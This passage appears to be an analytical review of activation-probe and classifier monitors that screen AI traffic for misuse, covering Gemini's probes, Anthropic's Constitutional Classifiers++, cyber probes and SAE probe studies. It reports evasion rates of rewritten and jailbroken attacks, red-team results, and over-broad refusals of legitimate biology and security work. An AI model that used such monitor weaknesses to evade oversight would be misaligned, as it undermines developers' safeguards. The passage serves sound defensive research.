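| Rolling attention (selected) | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 2.64 |
| Rolling attention, scored with MultiMax | 0.5 | 1.85 | 8.12 | 1.73 | 2.50 |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 2.38 |
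| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.01 | 13.42 | 2.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.37 | 55.41 | 3.71 |

The results show both missed attacks and false alarms on long inputs. The linear mean probe catches 86% of short attacks but fewer than 1% of long ones. The attention probe also misses most long attacks and raises no false alarms on ordinary long prompts. Kramár and colleagues describe its problem as too many alarms on long inputs, but these rates suggest dilution. The exponential moving average and MultiMax probes catch nearly every long attack but raise false alarms on 14% and 8% of ordinary long prompts, respectively. The selected probe keeps both error rates low.

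The long test sets are fairly small. The selected probe's 1.23% false-alarm rate comes from ten errors on 812 ordinary prompts. The researchers removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because they contained requests from the training data. The published miss rates are consistent with a final test on 231 attacks, of which the selected probe would have missed seven. The gap between miss rates of 3% and 88% is far too large to be chance, but the gap between 3.03% and 1.73% would be only three attacks.

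In Kramár and colleagues' results, the rolling probe scored with MultiMax does worse than Flash (2.04%) and Pro (2.21%) and better only than Flash Lite, although they write that it beats all the language models. The probe is still useful because it comes this close at less than a ten-thousandth of the running cost. The selected probe flagged only 6.7% of harmless security questions, against 14.1% for Flash, but it missed 26% of the attacks that developed over several turns, about twice as many as Flash.

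The ranking depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. The published totals match the nine error rates if each of the five miss rates has a weight of 2 instead of the stated 5. With a weight of 5, Flash would still come first, but the probe at 2.50% would overtake Pro. Kramár and colleagues also tried a weight of 1, which gave the selected probe a weighted error of 0.88%, ahead of Pro at 0.94% and Flash at 1.32%. This is partly because a developer can move a probe's threshold to suit new weights, while the prompted models only answered yes or no. However, the higher threshold made the selected probe miss 17% of short attacks and 10% of long ones. The researchers had used a weight of 1 earlier in the project, then raised it to 5 because misses were too frequent.

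At the threshold used for the table, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, or 7,000 per million. A developer who let this probe block requests on its own would turn away many innocent programmers.

### Training on long inputs, or searching for a better rule

Training the attention probe on long inputs cuts its miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%. Its weighted error falls to 2.38%, the lowest of any probe in the study. But training costs 22 times as much. At the width of Gemma 3 27B, a single layer's activations for a million tokens take about 11 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A full training set of such inputs doesn't fit in the chips' memory, so the training program has to keep moving data in and out.

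Paying 22 times as much to train one small probe may be acceptable for a company of Google's size, but it is a bigger obstacle to trying many designs. Kramár and colleagues tested about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe and arrived at variations on MultiMax. The final design reached a weighted error of 2.53%. Because the search used some long inputs to score candidates, this result is not purely a generalization from short text.

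The differences among the best probes are too small to identify a winner. In simulated repeats of the whole procedure, including the choice among 100 seeds, the selected probe beat the AlphaEvolve design 51% of the time and the ordinary attention probe more than 99% of the time.

The advantage also seems specific to distribution shift. On public datasets where training and test examples come from the same source, ordinary attention probes on Gemma 2 9B did as well as AlphaEvolve's designs. In the same experiments, the researchers' linear probes reached a median AUC of only 0.81, while logistic regression, which is also linear, reached 0.95 in earlier work. They suspect their training settings suited larger probes. Better training might therefore improve the linear probes in the Gemini comparison, but it would not remove the dilution from averaging over a million tokens.

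### Asking a language model about the unclear cases

A cascade combines the cheap probe with a language model. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If S ≤ τ₁, the probe clears the input.
- If τ₁ < S < τ₂, the language model decides.
- If S ≥ τ₂, the probe flags the input.

To find good thresholds, they imagine starting with the language model judging everything, then handing inputs over to the probe from both ends. Let L(k) be the change in total error when the probe clears the k lowest-scoring inputs, and R(m) the change when it flags the m highest-scoring ones. As long as the two groups don't overlap, the change from doing both is

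L(k) + R(m)

The developer can therefore handle the two ends separately, at each step handing the probe whichever group adds the least error per call saved. Handing over a group can even reduce the error, because the probe gets some inputs right that the language model gets wrong, so a cascade can have a lower error than either model alone.

The best cascade used Flash as its language model and had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the inference cost. It used one fixed pair of thresholds. Choosing at random between two pairs could match a particular budget more exactly, but an attacker could resend the same request until the random choice let it through.

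The reported cost, a fiftieth of that of running Flash on every input, is hard to reconcile with the number of inputs that Flash judged. Kramár and colleagues mostly give this as 8% of inputs, but they give 3% in parts of an appendix. If all inputs cost the same, the total would be about a twelfth or a thirty-third of the full cost. It could be a fiftieth if the probe sent Flash shorter inputs than average, but the researchers don't explain the difference. They also caution that most of the confidence intervals overlap, and they drew the curves by trying many thresholds on the test data, so the gain in accuracy is less well established than the large saving.

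The cascade performed worse with Pro than with Flash at every level of cost, even though the researchers did not count the cost of Pro's extra reasoning.

### Users who try to avoid detection

An attacker can change the wording of a request until the monitor no longer flags it. The selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks disguised with publicly known jailbreaks (methods for getting round a model's safeguards), and Flash missed 8.7%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the requests to disguise them, the selected probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. A separate automated judge checked that Gemini's answers were still harmful, to make sure the rewriting hadn't made the requests harmless.

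Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. A low error rate on ordinary attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe would stop such attackers. They suggest combining probes with measures based on the user as well as the single request.

### What Google has disclosed

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the successful deployment of probes against misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. They credit a Google team called Gemini Introspection with adding the probes to production. They do not say which design Google deployed, which threshold it uses or whether a language model checks the unclear cases. Anthropic reports the share of real traffic flagged for Claude, but Kramár and colleagues give no such figure for Gemini. They also do not say whether an alarm blocks the answer, alerts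 a reviewer or affects the user's account.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the safeguards more broadly, listing query filters, fine-tuning and input filtering without mentioning activation probes or flag rates. Google kept its safeguards against cyber misuse because Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of 12 hard security challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, although it completed none of 13 simulated attacks from start to finish.

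The same report says Gemini should answer requests to analyse publicly known vulnerabilities or discuss defensive programming. It may also answer general questions about attacks if they name no specific target and the information is easy to find elsewhere. A probe for this policy therefore has to separate requests by how much practical help the answer would give, which is much harder to label and learn than whether a prompt is about hacking.

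Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers safeguards that operate while the model is running in one section and monitoring and account enforcement after launch in another. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian press account, describes three layers of protection against jailbreaks. The first analyses the request and its context, the second uses internal components to detect inputs that only seem harmless, and the third monitors the model's reasoning and can end the conversation. Activation probes would fit the description of the second layer, but the article does not identify the components.

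## Screening every exchange with the Claude classifiers

The Gemini probes check a user's prompt, so they can flag it before the model begins to answer. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude also check the answer, which is harder because users see the words as the model produces them. An always-on monitor therefore has to keep updating its score during the answer, since a score that arrives only at the end is too late to stop users from seeing harmful text. It also has to flag few enough exchanges that ordinary users hardly notice it, and its developer has to decide beforehand what happens when it flags one.

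Cunningham and colleagues describe such a system, Constitutional Classifiers++, in a January 2026 paper. It guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If it raises an alarm while Claude is answering, the rest of the answer is blocked. The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language, from which Anthropic generates synthetic training examples. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a shorter account for general readers, gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

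### Reading the question and the answer together

Anthropic's previous system had one text classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. The second classifier's input didn't include the prompt, although the same answer can be harmless after one question and dangerous after another. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an *exchange classifier*, which processes the prompt and answer together. It checks the prompt first, then the whole exchange after each batch of new tokens, reusing its earlier computation. Their first version, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, took 50% more compute to run than the previous pair, which used a smaller model to check answers.

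To bring the cost down, they put a cheaper text classifier in front. It was about a third of the size of the main classifier, which they now fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and it passed on roughly 10% of traffic. If running the main classifier on everything costs 1, this cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43

The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, since it reads everything. A probe in its place costs almost nothing.

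### A probe that scores unfinished answers

The probe joins the activations of every layer at the current token into one long vector, ψₜ, and computes w · ψₜ + b. Probes that read fewer layers consistently let more attacks through. During training, the probe's score at token t is the average over the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (1/16) Σₖ (w · ψₜ₋ₖ + b), with k running from 0 to 15

The averaging protects against stray tokens, as the ten-token window does in the Gemini probe, but it adds a short delay. With a 16-token window, if harmless tokens score −4 and harmful ones +4, the average passes zero only at the ninth harmful token. Windows of about 16 tokens worked best, and much longer ones did worse. In deployment, an exponential moving average replaces the window because it needs only one stored number instead of the last 16 scores.

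Labels are a harder problem because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same paragraph about laboratory equipment. One goes on to ask for help with a weapon and is labeled 1, and the other stays harmless and is labeled 0. A language model computes its activations from the text so far, so the activations in the shared opening are identical and the probe must give both conversations the same probability p there. Ordinary cross-entropy adds −ln p for the first conversation and −ln(1 − p) for the second. The sum is smallest at p = 0.5, so training would push the probe toward that score even though the opening is harmless.

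Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the tokens. If ℓₜ is the cross-entropy at token t, the loss for one exchange is

L = Σₜ ωₜ ℓₜ, where ωₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The weights add up to 1, and most of the weight goes to the tokens where the probe assigns the highest probability of harm. The constant τ controls how concentrated the weight is on those tokens. A very large τ would weight all tokens equally. Cunningham and colleagues used τ = 1.

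For example, suppose the probe gives 180 positions in an exchange a score of −4 and the last 20 a score of +4. The table compares the loss under equal weights with the loss under these weights.

| | Equal weights | Weighted towards high scores |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange turns harmful in the last 20 positions | 3.62 | 0.03 |
| The exchange is harmless throughout | 0.42 | 4.01 |

In the first row the probe does what a developer wants, but equal weights penalise it heavily for rating the opening as harmless. With the new weights, the 180 opening positions together count for only 0.3% of the loss, so the penalty almost disappears. In the second row the probe raises a false alarm. Equal weights make this a minor error because the probe scored the other 180 positions correctly. But in use a single alarm cuts off the answer regardless of the earlier scores, so the new weights penalise it heavily.

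Cunningham and colleagues tested probes without the smoothing, without the weighting and without either. Each technique helped, and probes with both let the fewest attacks through. The researchers also tried training on the highest probability reached so far, which resembles how the monitor works in use, but this gave worse results. That method learns from only one position at a time, which can make training difficult.

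The researchers trained the probes on graded scores from a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, though yes-or-no labels worked about as well. A quarter of the available exchanges was enough for training. Storing every layer's activations was slower than recomputing them, so the researchers reran the model during training and tested several probes on the same activations.

They then compared this probe with the text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get past Anthropic's safeguards. With every threshold set to the same refusal rate on WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than the small text classifier and almost as well as the one fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

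The reported attack success rate is probably too low. The exchanges came from an existing collection, so the attackers had not adapted to this probe. Cunningham and colleagues also counted an attack as stopped if the classifier raised an alarm at any point in the answer, even after some harmful text had appeared, which they acknowledge may understate the success rate.

### Combining the two scores

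In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and passes those above a threshold to the classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The final score of an escalated exchange is

z = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are values before the sigmoid, so 0 corresponds to a probability of one half. If the probe gives an exchange +3 and the classifier gives it −5, the final score is 1.65 − 2.25, or −0.6. With an illustrative alarm threshold of 0, this score is too low to trigger the alarm, and the answer would continue.

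Averaging helps when two classifiers make different mistakes. The probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier ranked the collected attacks less similarly than the two text classifiers did. Combining the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, and cost less to run. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data itself, which somewhat inflates every pair's results, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier.

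The probe has more influence than the 0.55 suggests. If it gives a harmful exchange a low score, that exchange never reaches the classifier, so an attacker who gets past the probe has got past the whole system. Anthropic argues that getting past the probe is difficult because internal representations are much harder to manipulate than a model's output. The Gemini probe's poor results on reworded attacks are less encouraging, although that probe had a different design and targeted a different kind of misuse.

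### A month of real traffic

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They call this a shadow deployment, which usually means the system scores real traffic without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%.

The table compares this design with the three earlier ones. Costs are relative to that of the first design, which is set at 100. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions.

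| System | Relative cost | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The reduction in computing is the best supported of these results. The system with the probe uses about a fortieth as much computing as the single exchange classifier and an eighth as much as the cascade of text classifiers. The second ratio follows almost exactly from the escalation rates. Running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on 5.5% of traffic takes 0.055 on the scale used earlier, and 0.43 divided by 0.055 is about 8. Anthropic says the whole system needs roughly 1% as much computing as serving Claude Opus 4.

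The flag rate of 0.05% is a smaller improvement than Anthropic's comparison suggests. Anthropic compares it with the 0.38% of its first published version, a drop of 87%. But the researchers' own later implementation of the same design refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate systems, which use no probe, refused less than the system with the probe, at 0.038% and 0.036%. In ten million exchanges, the system with the probe would flag 1,400 more than the cascade of text classifiers. The probe's extra alarms on harmless science questions may be part of the reason, because its score makes up more than half of the final score. Different thresholds could also explain the gap.

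It is also somewhat unclear what the 0.05% measures. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of queries refused, though a true shadow deployment refuses no queries. Elsewhere they say the refusal rates of all four systems come from the first week after deployment. Anthropic's shorter account gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper gives it as the rate on all queries, including harmful ones.

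### What the red-teaming can establish

Anthropic offered red-teamers up to $35,000 for breaking the system. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. Nobody found an attack that made the system answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

This gives the system the lowest rate in the table, about 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, but one vulnerability is too few to support a ranking. If the system were as vulnerable as the cascade of text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the rate of the oldest system in the table, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. These figures treat attempts as independent, but people build on what worked before.

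The tests differed in other ways. The later rounds used four new questions out of eight, gave participants the grading criteria for sample questions and paid more for attacks that worked on many questions. The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the oldest system to Sonnet 4.5 in the newest. The results are good evidence that the new system is hard to break, but they don't show that replacing the text classifiers with the probe made it harder to break.

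Cunningham and colleagues also found during testing that bugs in the software surrounding the classifier could let attacks through. Even a perfect classifier can't block attacks in traffic that a configuration error keeps from reaching it.

### Ten million exchanges

At the published rates, ten million exchanges lead to 550,000 escalations and 5,000 flags, so the second stage clears about 99% of the exchanges the probe escalates. The probe's frequent false alarms are acceptable because nearly all of them use only a little extra computing and users don't notice them.

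The share of the 5,000 flags that are correct depends on how many of the ten million exchanges are harmful, which Cunningham and colleagues do not report. If, for illustration, 100 were harmful and the system caught every one, only 100 of the 5,000 flags, or 2%, would be correct. The other 4,900 would interrupt people with legitimate questions. If the system caught only half of the harmful exchanges at the same flag rate, 1% of the flags would be correct.

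With harm this rare, the flag rate and the false-positive rate are almost equal. The 4,900 false alarms among 9,999,900 harmless exchanges come to 0.049%, so Anthropic's looser wording about harmless queries would make little difference. The two rates would differ more if harm were more common. If 4,000 of the ten million exchanges were harmful and the system caught them all, four in five flags would be correct and the false-positive rate would be 0.01%. The published flag rate is consistent with both cases. It also doesn't measure misses, because a system that flagged 5,000 harmless exchanges and missed all 100 harmful ones would have the same 0.05% flag rate.

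For most people, one refusal in 2,000 exchanges is a minor nuisance. If flags fell at random, someone who had 500 exchanges with Claude in a month would have a 22% chance of getting at least one. But a classifier for chemical and biological weapons won't raise its false alarms at random. Suppose 1% of traffic, or 100,000 exchanges, is about chemistry or biology, and all 5,000 flags fall there. The overall refusal rate is still 0.05%, but a biologist would lose one answer in twenty, while most other users would never see a refusal. A developer would need flag rates by subject or profession to detect this, but the published figure is a single average.

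### Probes against cyberattacks

Requests about weapons are comparatively easy to screen, since few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make one. Computer security is harder because defenders and attackers both routinely look for flaws in software and write code to prove that the flaws are real. *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software during Anthropic's own testing. These findings would be as valuable to someone planning to break into the software as they are to the people who maintain it.

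Anthropic introduced six new probes with Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to track different kinds of cyber misuse. SC Media reports that they monitor the model's activations while it generates a response, as the weapons probe does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 states that their purpose is faster detection.

In the card, Anthropic is more cautious about how to respond to an alarm. It wrote that it might begin to block traffic it judged malicious, and that this could create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work. So at launch, the probes were mainly used to find misuse. A false alarm took up an investigator's time, but the user still got an answer. If alarms block requests, a false one stops a legitimate user from getting an answer, so a threshold that suited investigators may be far too low.

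### Blocking, and exceptions for professionals

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with safeguards that automatically detect and block requests indicating prohibited or high-risk uses, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. During training, Anthropic also experimented with reducing the model's cyber abilities. It intended to learn from this release before making its more capable Mythos models widely available.

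The published description does not specify whether activation probes do the blocking in Opus 4.7. It seems likely, given the probes in Opus 4.6 and those reported in Claude Mythos Preview, a model with stronger cyber abilities that only vetted partners could use. hugobowne's *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model's protection against cyber misuse relied on restricted access and on probe classifiers similar to Constitutional Classifiers. The probes covered three categories of activity, including prohibited use.

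The blog jcmunera warned security professionals that Opus 4.7 might refuse work that Opus 4.6 had accepted, and explained that such refusals were intentional. Both this warning and Anthropic's own remark about friction describe likely effects, and neither includes a count of legitimate requests refused. Disruption to defenders' work is therefore plausible but unmeasured. It could be considerable even at a low overall flag rate, for the same reason as with the biologist.

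Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program invites professionals who want to use Opus 4.7 for vulnerability research, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) or red-teaming. If a hired tester and a criminal send the same text, the model computes the same activations, so a probe gives both the same score however it is trained. The programme can distinguish them because it adds information about who the user is and whether a client has authorised the work.

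Verification has its own weak points. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse that its investigators disrupted, describes two relevant cases. In one, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Someone who stole a verified tester's key might likewise gain the tester's permissions. In the other, an attacker claimed that two companies they had broken into and extorted had also paid them legitimate rewards for reporting flaws. A record of such rewards would strengthen an application for verification.

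### One model with two levels of protection

With its later models, Anthropic made safeguards the main difference between its public and restricted products. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, are the same model in two configurations. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes the same arrangement. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 is the first Opus model to launch with safeguards of a similar class to Fable 5.1's, covering cybersecurity, biology and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers).

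These descriptions cover what the safeguards block, but they do not establish that a probe does the blocking. Whatever the mechanism, a miss now matters more. Opus 4.7 was weaker at cyberattacks than Mythos Preview, so a request that got past its safeguards received limited help. A request that gets past Fable's safeguards reaches the same underlying model that Anthropic keeps restricted under the name Mythos. The safeguards also have more capability to contain with each generation of Opus. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, tested without safeguards, was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cyber evaluations.

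The consequences of an alarm have changed too. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, complains that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions causes a switch from Fable to the older Opus 4.8. This suggests that the developer deliberately set a lower threshold and accepted more false alarms, since a user loses less by getting a weaker model's answer than by getting a refusal. A student with a textbook question may hardly notice the switch, but a biology researcher who is paying for the stronger model loses access to it mostly in their own field.

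Anthropic's September report provides some evidence from actual misuse. It covers notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and all but one, a case of illicit distillation, involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos and notes that safeguards greatly reduce the help available there. The safeguards may well have deterred attackers, but Fable 5 had been available for less than three months when the period ended, Mythos had few users, and investigators can only report what they detect. Attackers could also simply use Opus models instead, and several did so for long campaigns in the months after the six cyber probes were introduced. Anthropic credits its Threat Intelligence team with identifying these operations, so they don't show how many attacks the probes caught or missed.

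### Other developers

OpenAI also screens traffic in two stages. Cunningham and colleagues cite its system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which describe a fast first classifier that determines whether content is about biology. A second classifier, which uses more compute, then examines the content that the first one flags. Anthropic's first stage instead detects signs of an attempt to get harmful help. A topic filter should be harder to evade by disguising one's intentions, because a polite question about a virus is still about biology. But it also flags harmless content such as biology homework, so the second stage has more to process. It is unclear from the description whether OpenAI's first classifier takes text or activations as input.

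OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in the same week as Opus 4.6 and relied more on controlling access to limit cyber misuse. Nolan reports that paying users could use the model for everyday programming, but OpenAI delayed full access for developers who wanted to build it into their own software. Vetted security professionals could apply to a trusted-access programme for more sensitive work. OpenAI also announced "enhanced monitoring", which could mean a probe, a text classifier or a team of investigators.

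## Probes on raw activations and probes on learned features

The Gemini and Claude probes read the model's raw activations. A developer can instead pass each activation through a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and train the classifier on the resulting feature values. Rakuten's filter for personal data uses this kind of SAE probe. Goodfire, which helped build the filter, reports that SAE probes performed better on real messages than probes on raw activations. Researchers at MIT and Google DeepMind had already tried SAE probes on other tasks and mostly found that probes on raw activations performed better.

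### What the extra step changes

An SAE probe usually reads only a small set I of the features:

s = b + Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(x), with i running over I

Here fᵢ(x) is the value of feature i for the activation x. Developers commonly choose the set by averaging each feature separately over the positive and negative training examples and keeping the k features whose averages differ most. Suppose a feature for e-mail addresses averages 4.0 on messages with personal data and 0.1 on the rest, while a feature for commas averages 6.0 and 5.8. The differences are 3.9 and 0.2, so the developers keep the e-mail feature and drop the comma feature.

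Such a probe has few weights, and each belongs to a feature that a person may be able to name. If the probe did use the comma feature, a developer could spot and remove it. Nobody can tell from a raw probe's thousands of weights whether it responds to commas. The features may also depend less on quirks of the probe's training data, because the SAE learned them from a much wider range of text. Templeton and colleagues found that features learned only from text also responded to images, and that a feature for security vulnerabilities was active on both vulnerable code and discussions of vulnerabilities. They call these observations very preliminary.

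The main argument against using features is that the SAE discards information. It computes them from the activation, so they contain nothing the activation lacks and omit whatever the SAE fails to capture. An SAE probe can therefore do better only if the form of the features helps a classifier learn a better rule. SAE probes also take more compute. Rakuten's SAE turns 4,096-dimensional activations into 32,768 features, which takes about 134 million multiplications per token, compared with 4,096 for a linear probe, though this is still under 2% of what the underlying model needs.

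### Personal data in Rakuten's messages

Rakuten's filter removes names, addresses, phone numbers and e-mail addresses from messages before they reach outside model providers. It has to check every message, whether in English or Japanese. Because real personal data is sensitive, Goodfire trained the probes only on synthetic messages and had no access to Rakuten's production data while building them.

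The second model that the probes read, Llama 3.1 8B, serves as a *sidecar* to the one that answers the user. The system works in four steps:

1. It splits a message into chunks of at most 128 tokens. Activations tend to grow longer as a text goes on, which can confuse a probe, and short chunks limit this.
2. The sidecar processes each chunk, and the system records the activation at the end of layer 12 for every token.
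3. An SAE that Goodfire trained on English and Japanese web text turns each activation into 32,768 feature values, most of them zero.
4. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, labels each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an e-mail address or none of these.

Goodfire compared this SAE probe with probes that read raw activations, with attention probes on both raw activations and SAE features, and with DeBERTa, a small text model that it fine-tuned for the task. One test set resembled the synthetic training data, another included synthetic messages in the format of real ones, and the last consisted of real messages. Goodfire focused on recall, the share of personal data that a filter finds. On the real messages, the SAE probe had the highest recall of the probes. The ordinary probe on raw activations lost much more recall than the SAE probe from synthetic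 to real text, and the attention probes fell between the two.

DeBERTa, a text classifier considerably smaller than the sidecar, equalled the SAE probe on exact matches and beat it on partial ones without reading Llama's activations. An exact match requires the filter to find where an item starts and ends. A partial match requires it to flag at least half of the item's tokens as any kind of personal data. If the filter flags nine of an address's ten tokens, the result counts only as a partial match, whether the missed token is a comma or the house number.

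Goodfire argues that probes are easier to extend than fine-tuned classifiers. Once the sidecar is running, another probe adds almost no overhead and leaves the existing ones unchanged, while a fine-tuned classifier needs either more training or a second model. This is a good reason to prefer probes if the list of things to detect keeps growing, but it applies equally to probes on raw activations and probes on features.

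The most impressive figures come from comparisons with prompted models. Goodfire found that Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 51% when prompted to find personal data, while the SAE probe on the same model scored 96%. But only the probe had learned from labelled examples, so the gap reflects training as well as access to activations. The probe also cost a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1, both of which performed comparably as judges. That saving comes from the small sidecar, so a probe on raw activations would provide it too.

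Goodfire sells this technology. Its sales piece *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users* presents the filter as a product of Goodfire's Ember platform and puts the saving at 15 to 500 times. There is no known independent replication. A February 2026 notice on Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* announces the end of the company's SAE demo interface and API, but it is unclear whether this affected Rakuten.

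### A fair test on 113 tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with five standard classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, including recognising spam, picking out front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The probes read the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and the SAE probes used 16 or 128 features.

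Testing many SAEs and reporting the one that does best on the test data makes SAEs look good partly by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by imitating a developer who tries every method, keeps the one with the best validation score, and only then looks at its test score. They ran this procedure with and without SAE probes among the options. If SAE probes were useful, adding them would raise the average test score.

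With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The researchers then made training harder by using as few as two examples or making one class only 5% of the data, and again found no average improvement. They also flipped up to half of the labels. Because this corrupts the validation data too, they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe had no advantage.

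On 60 of the tasks, the researchers let SAE probes use the highest value that each feature reached anywhere in the text, while the raw probes still read only the last token. The share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, then fell to 8.7% after the researchers added attention probes, which read the whole text. Kantamneni and Engels, in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, describe this as a pattern throughout the project: results that favoured SAEs disappeared once they compared SAEs with a stronger method.

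Kantamneni and colleagues also changed the test data for eight tasks, for example by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE probes often performed worse on the changed data than logistic regression. One task was to detect whether a text contained the phrase "living room". A single feature did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. The feature was labeled "mentions of living rooms or parlors", but it tracked the English words more than the concept.

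### What the SAE leaves out

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test focused on changes in the data. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to recognise harmful intent. Some of the 4,046 training examples had a jailbreak attached. Others put a harmful request in an innocent setting, such as a question about how many words the request had. The 3,850 shifted test examples came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks and innocent settings.

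A linear probe on raw activations reached an AUC of 0.999 on the shifted examples. No single SAE feature could separate even the training examples. An SAE probe with about 20 features did well on new examples like those in training, but clearly worse on the shifted ones. The researchers had expected the reverse, because a probe with few inputs should be less able to pick up irrelevant patterns. Training the SAE further on conversations closed about half the gap.

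Smith and colleagues trained another linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations to check whether the SAE was discarding information that a probe needs. This probe scored only 0.0018 below the probe on the original activations on familiar data, but 0.048 below it on shifted data. A test on familiar data alone would not have revealed the loss.

A better SAE might reduce this loss. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and SAEs both fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. An SAE estimates all its features in a single step, while an older method called sparse coding searches for the best few directions for each activation separately. In an experiment where the true concepts were known, sparse coding recovered them where SAEs failed.

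But even a perfect SAE might not help with this task. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simpler concepts, and an SAE may represent misleading patterns as faithfully as relevant ones. Discussing the DeepMind results, the researcher Sam Marks objected that a complete and understandable decomposition of the activations might not make probes generalise much better. He considered the experiments weak evidence about how well SAEs identify a model's concepts. Smith and colleagues were measuring practical value, and in response to these and similar results they gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool.

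### Why Rakuten's result was different

Goodfire suggests that the shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in earlier studies. The DeepMind test doesn't rule this out, since a raw probe with an AUC of 0.999 is nearly impossible to beat. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses a harder test. Fomin, who works at the security vendor Zenity, combined 17 datasets of ordinary prompts and attacks on language models. He trained probes on 16 of them, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. On this test with Llama 3.1 8B, the raw probe's AUC was 0.912, down from 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, and the SAE probe's was only 0.838.

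A larger shift therefore doesn't reliably favour features, but Fomin's other results are more mixed. The table gives average accuracy on the omitted datasets, weighted by their size.

| Model | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.3% | 76.2% |

On Gemma, the SAE probe was better. On Llama, its average accuracy was lower, although it was more accurate on nine of the 17 datasets. Most of the gap comes from BIPIA, a large collection of attacks hidden in e-mails and other outside text, where the SAE probe was right 26% of the time and the raw probe 63%. Without BIPIA, the averages would be about 85% for raw activations and 83% for features. Which method appears better can therefore depend on the test data.

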